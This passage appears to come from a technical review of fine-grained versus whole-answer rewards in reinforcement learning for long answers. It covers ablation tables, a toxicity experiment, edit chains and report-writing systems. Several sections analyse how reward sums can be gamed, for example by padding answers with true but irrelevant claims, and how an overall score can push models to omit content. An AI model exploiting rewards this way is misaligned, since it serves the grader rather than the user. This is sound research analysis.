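Here $R_k$ is the score from reward model $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T^k_j$ is the position where part $j$ ends. The last term penalizes drift from the original model. It compares how likely the current and original models are to write the token that follows $s_t$, the text so far. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

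Apart from the penalty, the total for an answer is a weighted sum, so one label can offset another. A true but irrelevant sentence with no commas loses 0.3 for relevance and gains 0.5 for factuality, a net gain of 0.2. If a comma splits the same sentence into two irrelevant parts, it loses 0.6 for relevance, a net loss of 0.1. The completeness score is counted only once, however long the answer is.

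### Removing one reward at a time

To see what each label contributed, Wu and colleagues repeated the training without one of the rewards. The relevance and factuality columns give the share of parts in which the reward model found no fault. The completeness scores have no fixed scale, but higher is better.

| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
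| None | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| All but completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |
| All but relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| All but factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |

Without the completeness reward, answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information. Without the relevance reward, they grew from about 102 to 179 words, because the model copied large parts of the passages.

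One question was how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012. According to the passages, the disaster cost about $2 billion in total, including compensation and scrapping.

- Without the completeness reward, the model gave the total cost but never mentioned the accident.
- Without the relevance reward, it described the salvage at length and gave the total cost twice.
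- Without the factuality reward, it said that raising the ship alone had cost $2 billion.

Completeness depended on other rewards as well as its own. Training on the two local labels alone raised it slightly, from 0.065 to 0.123. Removing the factuality reward lowered it to −0.177, even though the completeness reward was still in place. This is probably because the factuality reward encourages the model to draw on the passages, which also brings in information that would otherwise be missing.

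Changing the weights had a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, the average answer shrank from 110 to 75 words and completeness fell from 0.241 to −0.231, with the weight on completeness unchanged. A label for the whole answer therefore doesn't guarantee the quality it measures, because the other terms in the sum can reward answers that lack it.

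These scores come from the reward models used in training, so each score unsurprisingly fell when its reward was removed. Word overlap with human-written answers, a separate measure, was highest with all three rewards (44.3). It fell slightly without the completeness reward (43.6) or the factuality reward (43.2), and much more without the relevance reward (38.5).

### One named quality or an overall preference

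For comparison, the same annotators judged pairs of complete answers, considering every error they could find. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train another copy of the language model.

On 200 test questions, annotators compared the model trained on the three labels with a model trained on preferences. They rated the first model better overall on 61 questions and worse on 49, with 90 ties. That margin could easily be due to chance, but the result is still respectable because the second model had trained directly on overall preferences. The difference was clearer on completeness alone, where the first model won 39 to 19. The second model also wrote more irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text than it had before preference training.

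The completeness reward model picked the more complete of two answers in 70.9% of cases. The overall preference model had more than twice as many training pairs but matched people's choices in only 57.2% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Wu and colleagues say this supports their view that overall judgments of long answers are more ambiguous than judgments of one specific fault.

Both reward models score the whole answer, so the gap between them isn't evidence that local labels are better than whole-output judgments. At most, it suggests that a model can learn one named quality of the whole answer more easily than an overall preference.

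Even that comparison is uneven, because a program, rather than people, ranked the pairs used to train the completeness model. The program matched each part of an annotator's corrected answer to the most similar source sentence. It did the same for four model-generated answers, then ranked them by how well their source sentences matched those of the corrected answer. A ranking computed by a fixed rule is more consistent than people's preferences, so it is probably easier to predict.

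A label can also be easy to predict because it covers only some aspects of quality. For example, an answer could use every important source sentence and still be badly organized, which might count against it in an overall preference judgment but would not affect its completeness label.

### The same total reward, placed differently

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue sentences that tend to provoke toxic text. They used Perspective, an existing toxicity detector that scores a text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). One model got a single reward at the end of its text,

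$$1-\text{Perspective}(y).$$

The other got a reward after each sentence $y_j$ for how much that sentence changed the score of the text so far:

$$\text{Perspective}(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})-\text{Perspective}(y_1,\dots,y_j).$$

These labels telescope, so they add up to the whole-text reward apart from a constant, but they place the reward differently. Suppose the score starts at 0.1, stays there after a harmless first sentence, jumps to 0.7 after an insult, and stays at 0.7 after a harmless third sentence.

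| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text reward | | | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rewards per sentence | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The insult lowers the total by 0.6 in both rows, from 0.9 to 0.3 in the first and from 0 to −0.6 in the second. With the whole-text reward, this penalty lowers the credit of all three sentences, but with rewards per sentence it doesn't affect the third, whose credit includes only rewards from that point on.

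Wu and colleagues generated four texts for each prompt and averaged the toxicity score of the most toxic one across prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training on the whole-text reward and 0.081 after training on rewards per sentence. Toxicity also fell in fewer training steps with the sentence-level rewards. Since the two kinds of reward have the same total, the sentence-level rewards must have done better because of where the reward was placed or because of other differences in training.

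The settings did differ, because the researchers tuned them separately for each reward. The penalty for drifting from the original model was three times as heavy with the whole-text reward, and they found that a heavier penalty leaves more toxicity. But the model with the lighter penalty also wrote more fluently, with a perplexity of 9.77 against 11.75 (lower means the text is more predictable to another language model). So it didn't reduce toxicity by sacrificing fluency, and the placement of the reward remains the best explanation. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, so each had only a few sentences to tell apart.

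### Chains of edits

Local labels can also guide revisions. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators highlight what they liked and disliked in long answers, then used the highlights to make training pairs. Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the answers, rewrote the disliked spans one at a time from left to right. An answer with five disliked spans becomes a chain of six versions, including the original, and the model learns to prefer the later version in each neighboring pair.

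The researchers annotated 277 answers this way, which gave 1,303 edits. They then compared several kinds of training pairs. Four people judged the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and the table gives each model's Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess.

| Training pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Two different answers, ranked by people | 1465 |
| Original answer and first edit | 1525 |
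| Original answer and final version | 1612 |
| Each version and the next, 277 pairs | 1620 |
| Each version and the next, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

A gap of 169 points means the model trained on full chains should beat the one trained on ranked answers about 73% of the time. This estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The models also differed in more than their training pairs. Those trained on edits were first trained to imitate the final versions, although this step alone brought no improvement.

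Most of the benefit doesn't require the intermediate steps. Pairs of original and final versions did almost as well as the full chains, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Each pair compares two complete answers, so local labels helped here mainly by producing a better answer to compare with the original.

The intermediate versions can even be misleading. Suppose the Lisbon plan has a Tuesday flight and a Tuesday hotel, but the traveler wants to arrive on Wednesday. An annotator marks both bookings. The first edit changes the flight and the second changes the hotel, so the version in between has clashing dates. The final plan is better than the original, but training on the first pair teaches the model to prefer the clashing plan to the original, which was consistent. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly warn that intermediate versions may be inconsistent in style or goals.

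The rewriting model received all the highlights at once and could adjust the text around a span. But the researchers discarded chains in which a single step changed separate places, so no step could move a section or rename something throughout an answer.

Omissions are difficult too. Annotators could mark a span as incomplete or one-sided, and also gave reasons for liking or disliking each answer as a whole. The rewriting model received only the reasons for the highlighted spans, and was told to keep the length about the same unless the feedback clearly called for a change.

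*PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes a way to use richer annotations without turning them into edits. Its annotators compare two answers, record whether each leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs, and describe any leak or omission. In one version of the method, a model reads all these annotations before it judges new answers to the same prompt.

### A whole-answer term against irrelevant facts

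A reward for factual claims can encourage a model to write true statements that don't answer the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

They added a whole-answer comparison to the reward. If an answer makes $T$ claims and a web search supports $F$ of them, the reward is

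$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer beats a reference answer}].$$

The second term rewards detail. For the third, a language model compares the answer with the original model's. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B changed when trained with different combinations of terms. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's answer would serve people asking the question better than the original's.

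| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Wins against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share supported and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share supported and whole-answer comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Training with only the claim-based terms raised the factual scores but made the answers worse overall. Adding the whole-answer comparison reversed that decline with little loss of accuracy. However, the final evaluation used much the same criterion as that comparison, and no people checked the results.

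The comparison is still one term in a sum, with a weight of 0.1. An off-topic answer with all 30 of its claims supported would score $30/31\approx0.97$, while a relevant answer that wins the comparison but has only 21 of 30 claims supported would score $21/31+0.1\approx0.78$.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found the same weakness when they tried to reproduce this method and four others. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because the factual term outweighed the relevance term. But there is no sign that this training run added such claims. They appeared in 36% of the model's biographies, at the low end of the range for methods that gave long answers (36% to 46%).

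The published gains did not reappear either. The share of supported claims in biographies rose by only about one percentage point. But Amatya and colleagues used a tenth of the original training, so they may have stopped too early to see the effect.

A reward for the whole output can also make omissions worse. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained models to describe images. When each caption received one overall score, the models soon wrote much shorter captions, and they invented fewer details partly because they mentioned less. Rewards based on comparing separate claims largely avoided this. A score for the whole output discourages omissions only if the judge can identify what is missing and lowers the score for it.

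### Mixing scores for sections and whole texts

Several systems from 2026 score both the parts and the complete text. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) adds together two scores, one for how well each branch of a research plan covers its key points and one for how well the final answer brings the branches together. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) rewards single actions, such as writing a paragraph, in one kind of training and the complete report in another.

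Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Academic Writing Workflows for Introduction Generation via Struct-Aware Policy Learning*, tested how much each kind contributes. Their models write the introduction to a research paper in a fixed order: background, problem, method and contributions. Each part gets the credit

$$\lambda A_{\text{whole}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{part}},$$

where the two terms measure how the whole introduction and that part compare with other attempts. Removing the whole-text reward lowered a combined quality score from 83.4 to 83.0 for one model and from 84.7 to 83.9 for another. Removing the separate credit for parts lowered it to 82.7 and 80.6.

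The whole-text reward therefore added little here, but there was little it could have added. It measured how closely an introduction matched the human-written original, not whether its argument held together, and the fixed order already determined much of the structure.

Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, got good results for research reports without rewarding the text as a whole. A judge reads each paragraph with the text before it and scores how well the paragraph follows the outline, fits what came before and addresses the question. The model writes eight versions of a paragraph from the same preceding text, and each version gets credit only for its own score. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on a benchmark of research reports.

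| Reward during training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 29.5 |
| One score for the complete report | 33.4 |
| Paragraph scores, added up at the end | 34.2 |
| Paragraph scores, each credited to its own paragraph | 35.6 |

As in the toxicity experiment, assigning each score to the part it judged worked better than giving every part the total. For a model four times as large, paragraph scores also beat a single score for the report (38.8 against 36.0). The same judge model supplied both the rewards and the final scores, but human annotators also ranked the reports from this method highest on average.

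These labels cover some interactions, because the judge has read the earlier paragraphs. When Xu and colleagues removed the score for fitting the earlier text, the larger model's result fell from 38.8 to 36.0, the same as with a single score for the whole report. The model also received the section titles in advance, so it didn't have to work out the overall structure.

The size of the parts also mattered. The smaller model did best when the researchers divided reports into six segments, scoring 37.0. With eight segments it scored 33.2, slightly worse than when trained on one score for the whole report.
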